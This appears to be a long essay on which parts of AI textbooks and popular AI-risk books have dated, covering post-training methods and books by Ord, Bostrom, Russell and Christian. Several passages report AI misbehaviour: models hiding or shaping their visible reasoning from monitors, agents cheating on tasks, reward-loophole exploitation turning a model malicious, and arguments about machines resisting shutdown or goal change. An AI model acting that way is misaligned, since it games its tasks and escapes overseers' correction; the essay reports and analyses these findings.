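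CISPO and GSPO keep the score the same but change how much weight each token gets. According to *MiniMax-M1*, CISPO without its limit on weights is the standard policy gradient, the basic calculation behind all these algorithms. Thinking Machines Lab says a programmer with suitable reinforcement learning code can switch to on-policy distillation by changing one line. The newest recipe also contains the older ones, since Xiaomi trained its specialist teachers in a fairly traditional way before merging them.

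A textbook finalized at the end of December 2024 would still explain PPO, DPO and GRPO correctly, and a few extra pages would cover CISPO and GSPO. Its chapter on combining the methods would have aged much worse. That chapter would naturally have presented the month-old Tülu 3 recipe (training on example answers, then DPO, then RLVR) as the best open one available. R1 came out a few weeks later, before the book could have reached a printer.

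Exercises that depend on particular models can fail within months. Thinking Machines Lab built its October 2025 tutorial on two Qwen3 models that readers could train through its service. By June 2026 it had retired both, so it added a note to the web page and moved the tutorial's code to newer models. In a printed textbook, the exercise would have stopped working after about eight months, even though the explanation around it was still sound.

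### Findings that change the advice

Some research changes what a careful author would tell developers to do without giving them a new tool. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why*, a study of how to train a model to behave well in situations its training did not cover. In experiments on older Claude models, the obvious approach of training on cases like the ones that worry developers improved the score on a test made of such cases but did not help on separate audits.

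Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better than training it against examples of bad behaviour, and cut its misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training it on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why, also helped. A chapter that told developers to collect examples of bad behaviour and train against them would now need a warning that a better test score may mean very little. But these results come from one company's models, so it would be premature to build a whole chapter on them.

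Another common piece of advice is to read the working that reasoning models write out before they answer, looking for signs that something is wrong. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in December 2026, reports that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible working, and that they have become better at controlling what that working shows when asked to. It also concludes that no other method can fully replace this kind of oversight yet. An author would therefore keep the advice but would have to state it less confidently.

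Both findings came after the final edits to Lambert's book in April 2026, the first by only about a month. An author can miss this kind of change more easily than a new algorithm because it has no name to look up in an index and the old advice still sounds sensible.

The pace may also be increasing. In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. The estimate is also of how fast models improve, and a textbook's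 advice need not go out of date at the same rate.

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in January 2025. Shorter updates between editions began that October because the field was moving too fast for one publication a year, even one that didn't need to be printed.

### How current is the book in a reader's hands?

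The age of a text depends on how long the publisher took to produce it and how long after publication someone reads it. Let P be the production time in months and E the number of months between editions. If readers arrive evenly during the life of an edition, the average reader arrives halfway through, so the average age of the text is:

P + E/2

With a production time of 12 months and a new edition every 48, the average reader's text is 36 months old. Cutting production to 4 months lowers the average to 28 months, while keeping 12-month production but publishing a new edition every 24 months lowers it to 24. These figures slightly overstate the age because publishers lock the text partway through production, so counting from the lock date is more accurate when it is known.

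The assumption that readers arrive evenly over time fits textbooks better than trade books, which sell mostly early on. If people read a trade book six months after publication on average, cutting production from 12 months to 4 lowers the average age of its content when read from 18 months to 10. A second edition two years later would come too late for most of them. Publishers therefore have more to gain from fast production for trade books and from frequent editions for textbooks.

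Age matters more for some chapters than for others. Suppose a share w of a book has a half-life of h months, so that half of it is still current after h months, a quarter after twice as long, and so on. The proportion of the whole book that is still current at age a is then:

sum of w × 2^(−a/h) over all the parts

The example below divides a technical book into three parts. The half-lives are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured real ones.

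| Part of the book | Share (w) | Half-life (h) | Still current at 12 months | Still current at 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations, such as the policy gradient | 50% | 120 months | 47% of the book | 38% of the book |
| Established methods | 30% | 24 months | 21% | 7.5% |
| Recipes and comparisons of models | 20% | 9 months | 8% | 0.5% |
| Whole book | 100% | – | 76% | 46% |

After four years, the foundations account for almost everything that is still current. The table also shows that fast production mainly benefits early readers. A book produced in 12 months is 76% current on the day it goes on sale, compared with 90% for one produced in 4 months. Four years later, the figures are 41% and 44%.

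One could also use the formula to guess how faster research would affect the book. If the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic halved the two shorter half-lives and left that of the foundations unchanged, the book would be 65% current at 12 months instead of 76%, and 40% at 48 months instead of 46%. That assumption is very uncertain, for the reasons already given.

The formula's biggest weakness is that it models a book as going out of date gradually, one passage at a time, when a change of paradigm can date many chapters at once. R1 changed what an author would write about reinforcement learning, reward models and training data, all in the same month. A book finished just before then might have become more outdated in that month than the formula predicts for a year. The formula also covers only what is in the book, so a book can score well while missing a topic that readers now need.

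The formula also cannot account for passages that become more current with age, as some do. A section on on-policy distillation written in the summer of 2023 would have seemed like a specialist digression for almost two years, but by 2026 it would have been one of the most useful parts of the book.

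## Popular books written before ChatGPT: which chapters dated first

Popular books on AI risk contain few training recipes, so rapid changes in post-training methods hardly affect them. The first passages to go out of date were descriptions of the AI systems of the day and guesses about which kind would come next. Chapters on what a capable machine would have reason to do have lasted much better, and some that looked obsolete in 2023 have become relevant again.

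### *The Precipice*: four risks, and all of them moved

Ord's book is the easiest to assess because he revisited it publicly in a February 2024 talk, which covered climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

In the pages on AI, Ord had focused on a scenario from Yudkowsky and Bostrom in which an agent with the wrong goals outwits the people trying to stop it. That scenario suited the game-playing agents of 2019, but language models had since taken their place. Ord told his audience that these were "not (inherently) agents", so the scenario no longer applied directly. He expected people to succeed in turning language models into powerful agents, but they did not have to build them. A laboratory might build a safe system that was not an agent and use it to work on the safety of agents, or governments might ban advanced agents and allow other AI systems.

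The problem of values had changed too. A language model had probably been trained on more academic ethics than Ord had read, so the difficulty was now making the machine care about ethics rather than giving it information about ethics.

Ord knew about the danger of a race when he wrote the book, but the competitors changed. The first were OpenAI and DeepMind, later joined by Anthropic. In 2023 Microsoft used its investment in OpenAI to challenge Google's search business, releasing a chatbot that threatened revenge on a journalist for a negative story about it. Google merged its two AI laboratories and rushed language models into its products. Ord worried that Microsoft and Google understood the dangers less well than the laboratories did and would push them into riskier releases. He also thought the cost of computing had made it impossible to run a leading laboratory as a nonprofit.

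Governments had done little about AI when the book went to press. Between October 2022 and November 2023, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, President Biden signed an executive order on the safety of frontier systems, and 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. Ord considered the new governance good, the race between companies bad and the shift to language models mixed. In this report's terms, the book's picture of the technology had been replaced, its treatment of the race was out of proportion, and most of the politics was missing. None of the changes Ord listed refuted outright a claim the book made about AI.

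The climate pages dated because the outlook improved. Many of the most dire forecasts had assumed an emissions path called RCP 8.5, and by 2024 the world was clearly on a much lower one. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. When Ord wrote, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a likely range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C, with about a one-in-six chance of more warming, and much of the existential risk came from those higher values. The new likely range was 2.5°C to 4°C, with a 95% chance of less than 5°C.

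Ord distinguished between a risk that has fallen and one that was overestimated, a distinction that is useful for any dated passage. Emissions fell below the old forecasts partly because people acted, so the risk he had described was real at the time. Researchers also learned more about the climate's sensitivity, which had not changed, and found that the worst cases had been less likely all along. His update was incomplete because it left out that the IPCC, between its fifth and sixth assessments, also lowered the temperatures at which it expects several kinds of serious harm.

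Ord had written in the book that a war between great powers seemed "almost unthinkable" in the 2020s. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made that sentence read very oddly, though it did not refute it, because Russia and the United States have not fought each other directly. He had also printed a graph of nuclear stockpiles falling since 1986, but by 2024 he thought they would most likely rise. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to lapse in February 2026, and a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the money for work on reducing nuclear risk had pulled out. He had put the existential risk from nuclear war no higher partly because nobody knew how a war with current arsenals could cause extinction, and a new arms race would weaken that reason.

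The pandemic pages went out of date first, because Covid struck just as the book was published. Ord withdrew the claim about humanity uniting, and the timescale for vaccines changed. Vaccines had typically taken decades to develop, and the record was ten years, but several Covid vaccines were ready within a year. Ord also said that the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had not lived up to his very high regard for them. By then AI had also become relevant to pandemic risk, because language models could help people with bad intentions learn to make a pathogen. A reader in the summer of 2020 would have noticed the gaps in the pandemic pages at once, but would probably have found nothing wrong with the pages on AI.

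### How Ord's 2024 review has aged

The talk is now almost three years old, and the book it corrected has become the better guide on one point. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Ord was still grateful that a language model is "not an agent by default". That is true of a model that has only learned to predict text, but companies now train their models to carry out long tasks and sell them as agents. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, that about 10,000 agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). Ord's statement was accurate, and he had said that such agents were likely, but he gave too much weight to the option of keeping language models from being agents, which the leading laboratories did not take up.

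Ord's remarks about a plateau have aged worse. Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would pass quickly through the human range of ability because nothing about that range is special. Ord replied that the range is special for language models because they learn from human writing, which brings them quickly towards the human level, where they might then level off. He made this conditional, saying that "without some new approach" they might not exceed the best humans in each field.

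DeepSeek released R1 eleven months later and made reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) the new approach. A program that checks answers will reward a correct proof even if no person has written one like it. Ord himself explained in 2025 that AlphaGo Zero had gone far beyond human players because reinforcement learning can produce skills that people lack if performance can be rated objectively. He was talking about games, but the same holds for mathematics and code.

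Ord had also suggested in 2024 that progress might slow beyond the human level, and in 2025 he thought he could see a slowdown. OpenAI had used about ten times as much computation on GPT-4.5 as on GPT-4, and the result was worse at quite a few things. The companies had turned to giving models more time to work on each question, which Ord showed could become very expensive. If a transformative model would need 10,000 times as much training computation as GPT-4, and developers got the same ability from longer thinking instead, each use would cost roughly 10,000 times as much. A system that might have cost $1 an hour to run would then cost $10,000 an hour.

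METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving twice as fast as before, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting slowdown. The argument about cost has held up better. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout the 88 hours, the Navier–Stokes result took 880,000 agent-hours, which few customers could afford. Ord had also warned that companies might keep their strongest systems for internal use. In October 2026, according to Retraction Watch, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released.

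Ord's favourable verdict on governance also needs correcting, because President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. When asked in 2025 whether his 1 in 10 estimate of the overall risk from AI had gone up or down, Ord said he was not sure.

### *Superintelligence*: the routes

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) opens with a survey of AI at the time, and that chapter was bound to date first. Bostrom called essentially all the systems in use narrow, and thought Google's search engine was arguably the greatest AI system anyone had built. He introduced neural networks as one of two methods that had caused excitement in the 1990s, and said he did not mean to rank them above the many other techniques in machine learning. Neural networks now underlie all the leading language models, so the chapter gives them far too little attention by today's standards, although its statements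 about 2014 hold up.

Some of Bostrom's forecasts were too slow. He wrote that Go programs had reached strong amateur level by 2012 and might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the same rate. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, years earlier than that, though the blogger Terence Eden, in *Book Review* (April 2026), counts the prediction among those that were "spot on". Bostrom also reported surveys in which the median expert gave machines a 10% chance of matching humans in most professions by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. He thought these figures gave too little probability to later dates.

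In chapter 2, Bostrom described the possible routes to superintelligence: AI, copying a human brain into software, improving human biology, connecting brains to computers, and better networks of people. In the 2016 paperback, AI and brain emulation get about eight pages each, and biological improvement gets eleven. Eden found the material on genetic enhancement too long. Bostrom's conclusion that AI was the most likely route still holds, but the way he divided the pages would be hard to defend today, and the chapter omits the route that companies took. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On*, a sceptical review from 2024, points out that researchers did not publish the design behind ChatGPT until 2017.

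The chapter on the speed of an intelligence explosion is more difficult to mark. Bostrom treated the rate of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = effort applied to improving it ÷ difficulty of improving it

Bostrom expected a crossover point, after which the system does most of the work of improving itself and progress may become very fast. One project might then get so far ahead that it could impose its goals on the world. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) collected the early objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that innovation is spread across too many people and places for one project to outpace all the others. The researcher Katja Grace found little evidence that more spending on a technology reliably speeds it up. Bengio suspected that complexity limits intelligence, so that computers might become as smart as people but no smarter.

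Hanson has been right so far about the lead. In 2025 Ord's interviewer described three or four companies' models as roughly level. Bengio's objection has dated more than the chapter, because by May 2023 he was among those calling for governments to treat extinction from AI as a global priority. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which is the kind of thing Bostrom meant by the crossover, though people still run the laboratories. The chapter's forecast remains open, and none of the four labels fits it.

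### A test sentence about language

Bostrom wrote in chapter 1 that an AI that understood language as well as an adult would probably either be able to do everything else human intelligence can do or be "but a very short step" away from it. He was drawing on a common view that understanding language is "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building general intelligence.

Eden called this "perhaps a little wide of the mark". He wrote that computers could now mostly interpret natural language, but that this had not led to general intelligence or to faster progress in art and science.

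The part about science was out of date after about five months because AI systems have accelerated mathematics. After the Navier–Stokes result in September 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI described the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The 722 manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems.

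The rest of Eden's verdict has held up better. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The experiments cost thousands of dollars, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 15% of the human method's gain while Claude Fable 5 got 2%. A system that can settle a famous conjecture but fails at this task does not do everything that human intelligence can.

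The first half of Bostrom's sentence was wrong, because fluent language arrived without the rest. Whether the second half was wrong depends on what counts as a short step. The sentence looked naive in 2023, but four years after ChatGPT's release it looks much closer to the truth than Eden allowed. A few pages earlier, Bostrom had given a reason for caution that partly applies to language too. He recalled that people once expected a chess champion to need general intelligence, until a fairly simple special-purpose program turned out to be enough.

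### *Superintelligence*: giving a machine values

Most critics now say that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has aged in Chapter 12. Bostrom pointed out that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so a programmer who wanted a machine to promote it would have to define it, ultimately in mathematical operators and memory addresses. He thought it was hopeless to write out human values completely in this way, and he called the search for an alternative worthy of the next generation's best mathematicians.

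*alignment is proven tractable* (2026) agrees that this correctly described the state of the art in 2014 but argues that language models have made it out of date. A model learns roughly what "happiness" means from the way people use the word, so developers can describe the behaviour they want in English, as they did with InstructGPT and Constitutional AI. The post calls the problem tractable rather than solved, since users can still trick models out of their training and the training sometimes fails even when nobody is trying to trick the model.

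Ernest Davis, an early critic, anticipated part of this. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 20* quote his view that understanding ethics as people do was "one of the easier problems facing AI". Davis noticed that Bostrom assumed machines would master vision and social manipulation, which are as impossible to specify by hand as ethics is. A machine that could manipulate people would have to know what they consider moral. Davis proposed telling it not to do anything that a list of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. This was useless at the time because no machine could have followed the instruction, but a current language model could make a fair attempt.

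Davis added that once a machine understands morality, it is hard to see what would stop us from getting it to comply. That was too optimistic. *alignment is proven tractable* describes models that still knew ethics but became unpleasant and untrustworthy on unrelated subjects after developers trained them only to write insecure code.

Bostrom argued that a superintelligence might understand perfectly well what its programmers meant and still pursue the goal they had written, though critics sometimes claim he thought it would misunderstand us. He mistakenly warned that people could not wait until a machine understood their intentions before giving it values, because by then it would resist the change. Developers of language models first train the model on text until it understands a great deal, then instil values. So far this has mostly worked, apparently because the model has no strong goals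 to defend at that stage.

The closest thing in the book is what Bostrom called motivational scaffolding, in which a machine starts with temporary values and receives its permanent ones once its concepts are good enough. He also listed reinforcement learning. The next set of notes, *Superintelligence 21*, recommends studying two proposals by Paul Christiano, who later helped to develop RLHF, including one that avoids learning values altogether. The chapter therefore contains some of the right ideas, but the method that companies adopted has replaced its main line of thought.

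### *Superintelligence*: instrumental goals and strategy

Chapter 7 has hardly dated, because neither of the two claims Bostrom defended in it depends on how the machine is built. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Quillette's gloss, that a superintelligence's goals may differ from ours, leaves out that the thesis is about which combinations are possible. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, keeping their final goals unchanged and acquiring resources. In 2015, Brundage identified these two claims as the basis of some of the book's most important insights.

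A more serious criticism is that the claims may matter less for the machines we have. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* argues that the case for catastrophe depends on one "extremely specific model" of advanced AI, in which the machine calculates which action best serves a fixed goal. Language models have given this view little support. When they misbehave, they often seem to be playing a bad character. *alignment is proven tractable* reports that a model that had learned to exploit loopholes in its training later became malicious, but not if its developers had told it that exploiting them was allowed. Being told this would give an agent that simply maximised a goal no reason to act differently.

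This weakens chapter 8 more than chapter 7. Chapter 8 describes a machine that implants electrodes in people's brains to make them happy. Companies are now training models to pursue objectives over long tasks, and the more they succeed, the more chapter 7 applies. In 2023 it was reasonable to call chapter 7 out of proportion, but the rise of agents has made that criticism harder to defend.

The strategy chapters lasted because their advice was too general to refute easily. Brundage found them lucid but abstract. Bostrom recommended speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, but said little about which technologies he meant or how to do it. He urged AI projects to collaborate but did not explain how competing companies could be brought to do so. His section on the dangers of a race describes the situation that Ord found in 2023 and has gained in importance. One of his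 few concrete suggestions was a network of donors who understood existential risk. Effective altruism is the movement nearest to that description, and Eden considers it "hopelessly compromised".

Bostrom's classification of AI systems has also proved useful. It divides them into oracles that answer questions, genies that carry out commands and sovereigns that act on their own. Quillette classes ChatGPT as an oracle and OpenAI's customisable chatbots of November 2023, which could take actions, as genies.

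Bostrom wrote in the preface to *Superintelligence* that he had probably got many things wrong. According to Brundage, by 2015 he had told an interviewer that his ideas had gained traction at large technology companies. That influence makes the book's accuracy hard to judge, since some of its warnings may not have come true partly because people read them.

### *Human Compatible*: the diagnosis outlasted the remedy

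Russell's book consists of a diagnosis and a remedy. The diagnosis, which he called the King Midas problem, is that a machine with a fixed objective will pursue what we wrote down, including the parts we got wrong. Midas starved because he got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold.

Russell's remedy was to make the machine uncertain about what people want and let it learn from their behaviour. The book's most original argument is that such a machine has a reason to let itself be switched off. Suppose it thinks a plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to its owner. If it acts at once, the average result is +2. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it proposes the plan and lets the owner stop it, the owner will accept the good plan and block the bad one, so the average is (10 + 0) ÷ 2 = +5. Writing U for the plan's unknown value and E for the average over the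 machine's beliefs:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring to an owner who knows U, and the right side is the best the machine can do alone. If the machine is certain that the plan is good, the two sides are equal and it gains nothing by deferring. Deferring also helps less if the owner makes mistakes.

Companies adopted half of Russell's proposal. In RLHF the machine learns from human preferences, but a standard reward model gives each answer a single score with no measure of uncertainty, and training pushes the language model towards high scores. This leaves out the uncertainty that was supposed to make the machine defer to people. Constitutional AI moves further from the proposal, since developers write down what they want. With RLVR they return to the kind of fixed objective Russell had warned against, in the form of a checking program.

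Some of the behaviour Russell hoped for appeared anyway. *alignment is proven tractable* notes that current models can usually tell which of several meanings a user intends, often ask when they cannot, and follow the spirit of a request. They do this because they learned from human language and from examples of good answers. Russell's argument would have explained why a machine should keep deferring as it became more capable, and nobody has a comparable argument for language models. His proposal, in chapters 7 and 8, seems to have been replaced in practice, though nobody has shown it was wrong.

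These developments have strengthened the warning. In a classic example from the era of game-playing agents, a program learned to lure its opponent off a cliff, collect an extra life, and repeat this forever. Training on automatic checks has made that kind of behaviour a commercial problem. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the security company Gray Swan recorded agents cheating on tasks at rates ranging from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

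Russell's chapter on how AI might progress dated soonest. He listed language and common sense among the breakthroughs still to come, and within about three years the public was using ChatGPT. Ord recalled in 2024 that Russell had correctly predicted that machines would then read vast amounts of human writing, which became the source of their knowledge of values. Russell added an afterword in 2023, but the body of the book still describes machine reading as a future development.

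### *The Alignment Problem*: old chapters that became current

Christian's book has three parts. The first, on systems that make predictions, has chapters on representation, fairness and transparency. The second, on agents, covers reinforcement, shaping and curiosity. The third, on learning from people, covers imitation, inference and uncertainty. Much of the book is history, which helps it age well.

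The chapter on fairness is the most durable, because its central result is mathematical. Courts in the United States use scores to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Researchers found that a score cannot be fair in every reasonable sense at once if the groups it covers reoffend at different rates. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, v the share of those flagged as high-risk who do, and m the share of reoffenders the score misses. The share of harmless people wrongly flagged is then:

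p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × (1 − m)

Suppose that in each of two groups, 70% of the people flagged by a courtroom risk score reoffend, and the score misses 30% of reoffenders. If half of the first group reoffend, the score wrongly flags 30% of those who don't. If a fifth of the second group reoffend, it wrongly flags 7.5% of those who don't. Better AI won't remove this gap unless it predicts perfectly. A book on alignment written today would give more room to language models and less to courtroom scores, so the chapter is still correct but somewhat out of proportion.

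Christian's chapter on transparency has dated more. Its examples are models that sort patients or recognise pictures, and its lesson that an accurate model may be relying on a dangerous shortcut still applies. But it was written too early to cover overseeing language models by reading their written-out reasoning, or the evidence that this kind of oversight is becoming less reliable.

Christian's chapter on reinforcement, which traces reward from early animal experiments to game-playing programs, could have seemed like background when chatbots took over in 2023. Since R1, it has described the main stage of training for many leading models. The next chapter, on how badly chosen rewards produce strange behaviour, has become topical for the same reason. The chapter on curiosity has not regained as much relevance. It concerns agents that explore video games for the sake of novelty, which is a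 small part of what companies do now.

The chapter on imitation is the most surprising case. A program that only copies an expert's driving does well until it drifts slightly off course. It then meets situations the expert never got into, so it makes larger errors and drifts further. One solution in the chapter is to let the program drive and have the expert say what it should have done at each point. On-policy distillation, one of the main techniques of 2026, applies the same idea to text, with a teacher model in the expert's place. A reader who understood the chapter in 2020 would have had little trouble following the technique.

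RLHF appears in the chapter on inference, in an experiment where people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly choosing the better of two clips. The experiment is one episode among several, though two years later the method was behind ChatGPT. In 2024 Christian remarked that RLHF and Constitutional AI had worked better than expected. He had picked the right experiment but given it too little space. That shortfall looks smaller now than it did in 2024, because RLVR has since taken over much of RLHF's role.

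### Fastest and slowest

The ranking below is largely a matter of judgement. Of the four authors, only Ord went through his own book risk by risk, and he did not rank the parts. Reviewers disagree about *Superintelligence*, and the ratings for the other two books come from comparing their chapters with what companies later did. How much events such as Covid and R1 damage a chapter is disputed, although their dates are not. A reader interested mainly in courtroom algorithms would rate Christian's book as more current than it appears here. The slow column also favours abstract chapters, because they make fewer claims that events could contradict. A table drawn up in 2023 would probably have put Bostrom's instrumental goals and Christian's reinforcement chapter each in the other column.

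| Book | Dated fastest | How | Dated slowest | Why it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Precipice* | Pandemics | Refuted on global unity, replaced on vaccine times, Covid missing | The danger from AI agents | Language models became agents after all |
| *Superintelligence* | Present capabilities and routes (chapters 1 and 2) | Out of proportion, with language models missing | Instrumental goals (chapter 7) | Does not depend on how developers build the machine |
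| *Human Compatible* | How AI might progress (chapter 3) | Replaced when language models arrived | The King Midas problem | Training on fixed checks made it more common |
| *The Alignment Problem* | Transparency | Written-out reasoning missing | Fairness | Its main result is a theorem |

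## Textbooks: which chapters had to be rewritten

Most authors revise in private, so readers of *Superintelligence* or *The Alignment Problem* have to work out for themselves which chapters are out of date. Lambert wrote *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* on a public website and kept a changelog, so we can see which chapters he had to revise before the book was printed. For the other two textbooks, we can only compare the contents with what happened afterwards.

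### Lambert's drafts

In August 2024, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Basics* (Lambert, 2024) was barely an outline, with 14 chapters in 14 pages. Eight chapters had only a heading, and the introduction was still the template's sample text. Lambert had properly drafted only the chapter on rejection sampling.

In rejection sampling, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and developers train the model on the best ones. They can choose the best answer to each prompt or the highest-scoring answers overall. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four answers each, choosing the five highest scores overall gives two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best answer scored only 0.6. This method may therefore drop the prompts that are hardest for the model.

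By April 2025 Lambert's book had 19 chapters and 106 pages before the bibliography. The rejection sampling chapter was still about five pages long, with almost the same headings in the same order. The method, which involves picking the best of several scores, had not changed.

The table shows how some of the chapters changed from the August draft towards print. The lengths come from the contents pages. The last column gives changes that Lambert listed after April 2025 in the changelog, his January 2026 status update or his launch post. The table leaves out the corrections and polishing he did on every chapter for print.

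| Chapter | August 2024 | April 2025 | Changes listed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning algorithms | Two equations, several empty headings | 19 pages | GSPO, CISPO and others by January 2026, a summary sheet in February |
| Reasoning | Absent | 5 pages | Revised in June 2025 and again by January 2026 |
| Tool use | Absent | Absent | New chapter in July 2025 |
| Synthetic data and distillation | Empty heading | 2 pages | On-policy distillation, just before printing |
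| Direct alignment (DPO) | Empty heading | 9 pages | Revised in February 2026 |
| Products and model character | Absent | 3 pages | Expanded in March and April 2026 |
| Preference data | Empty heading | 10 pages | None by name |
| Reward models | Empty heading | 7 pages | None by name |
| History | Outline | 2 pages | None by name |
| Definitions | 2 pages | 4 pages | Notation and terminology |
| Rejection sampling | About 5 pages | 5 pages | None by name |

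A changelog records what its author thought worth mentioning, so "none by name" does not mean nothing changed. Lambert said in January 2026 that he had updated many chapters to match current practice, but he did not list them.

### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

Lambert revised the reinforcement learning chapter more than any other. His changelog on the book's website has an entry for it in each of the first three months of 2025. In January he covered PPO, GRPO and the older, simpler REINFORCE algorithm. In February he recorded "policy gradient finalization", and in March he improved the same material again. He may have written up GRPO in January, eleven months after the paper that introduced it, because DeepSeek released R1 that month, or because the chapter was next on his list.

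GSPO and CISPO came out in the summer of 2025, and Lambert had added both to his book by the following January. He was right to keep PPO as well, because it helps readers understand CISPO. In the launch post on Interconnects, he divides PPO's clipping into six cases, according to whether a token's advantage is positive or negative and whether its probability ratio is below, inside or above the permitted range. Clipping takes effect in only two of these cases, and a reader who knows which two can immediately see what CISPO changes.

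Lambert estimated in the same post that reinforcement learning makes up about 25% of the book. In April 2025 the chapter on algorithms was 18% of the text, or 23% with the reasoning chapter included. The share grew by more than a third if he was counting only the algorithms chapter, but hardly changed if he was counting both.

The reasoning chapter was too short. In the April introduction, Lambert divided post-training into training on example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers (RLVR). He said the book would concentrate on preferences, an area he called "far more established" than RLVR. This was true, since RLVR had only had a name for five months. But R1 had been out for three months, and reasoning got 5 pages, compared with 9 for DPO and 10 for collecting preference data.

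He began to correct this almost immediately. The June 2025 revision was mostly improvements to the material on RLVR and reasoning. By January he had updated a large table of technical reports and added a section on rubrics, which are lists of marking criteria that let developers apply something like RLVR to answers no program can check.

### Old ideas that needed new chapters

Lambert added tool use and on-policy distillation, although both ideas are older than the book. OpenAI's WebGPT, a language model that looked things up in a web browser, dates from 2021, and Lambert cited it in the 14-page draft. The first paper on on-policy distillation came out in June 2023, eleven months before he bought the book's web address.

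Developers had come to rely on these two methods much more than before. An author surveying the literature in 2024 would have found both but had little reason to give either a chapter. Reading more papers would not have prevented the omission, because Lambert needed to know what the leading companies would be using two years later.

Distillation also became a political subject. In April 2025 the book covered it and synthetic data together in two pages, but the printed version has a chapter on distillation, from the research of 2015 to the multi-teacher version in DeepSeek V4. Lambert wrote on Interconnects that policy debates often treat distillation as something nefarious, and that it was "really nice to have a boring textbook chapter" on the subject. Part of the chapter's value therefore comes from a change in public debate that would not have appeared in technical papers.

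In the abstract on the book's website, as it stood in July 2026, Lambert lists on-policy distillation among the main stages of training, alongside reinforcement learning. He puts tool use with the advanced topics, which he describes as understudied or emerging. That placement already looks a little cautious, because companies were selling agents that year that use tools constantly.

### How much of the rewriting was due to research?

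On 2 January 2026 Lambert announced in *RLHF Book status update* that he had spent the past month on a "top to bottom update", which lengthened the PDF from about 150 pages to about 200. New research accounts for only some of the added pages.

He listed five larger changes. Three reflected developments in the field: newer algorithms such as GSPO and CISPO, the reasoning reports and rubrics, and revisions to match current practice. The other two were clearer explanations and more consistent notation, which the book would have needed even if research had stopped in April 2025. According to the December changelog entry, he was working from his editors' feedback. He gave no page counts for each change, so nobody outside the project can say how the 50 pages were divided among them.

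Some corrections fixed errors that had been there from the start. The January update repaired a diagram of RLHF that Lambert had first published in a December 2022 blog post and that he said contained "a bunch of minor errors". The worked example in the August 2024 draft has a similar mistake, numbering the 20 scores from 0 but listing one of the five best as number 19 when it is number 11. Such mistakes are not evidence of how fast research moves, because a careful reader could have found them on the first day.

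Reordering the chapters was also ordinary editing. Lambert rearranged the website in January to match Manning's structure, and planned to link the chapters on constitutional AI and synthetic data so that the printed book would read better from front to back. His expansions of the chapter on products and model character are harder to classify, because the changelog includes no reason for them.

If the text had been locked in July 2025, a year before publication, the tool-use chapter would just have made it into print, but the book would have lacked GSPO, rubrics, on-policy distillation and probably CISPO. It would also have been less readable, since most of the editing came later. If the text had been locked in January 2026, about as late as a university press might have allowed, the main omission would have been on-policy distillation. That is a real gap in a 2026 textbook, but a reader could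 fill it with a single paper.

### The parts that stayed put, and the title

After the rejection sampling chapter, the history chapter was the most stable. In April 2025 Lambert divided the history of RLHF into work before 2018, work on language models from 2019 to 2022, and the period since ChatGPT. He kept these three periods in the printed book. They were easy to keep, though, because the last one had no end date. A historian writing in 2026 might well begin a fourth period with R1.

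The book also still covers the origins of RLHF in economics, philosophy and optimal control, but they no longer come first in its abstract. In the 2024 and 2025 drafts, Lambert wrote that the book "starts with" them. By July 2026 he mentioned them in almost the same words, but under "broader topics", after all the stages of training.

The title was harder to change than any chapter. The August 2024 draft was billed as the basics of RLHF. By April 2025 the subtitle described the book as an introduction to "RLHF and post-training". Manning sold the early-access edition as *The RLHF Book*, and Lambert wrote in its welcome note that he wanted it to be the "canonical reference" for RLHF. The printed book's subtitle mentions both alignment and post-training, but the title still names only RLHF.

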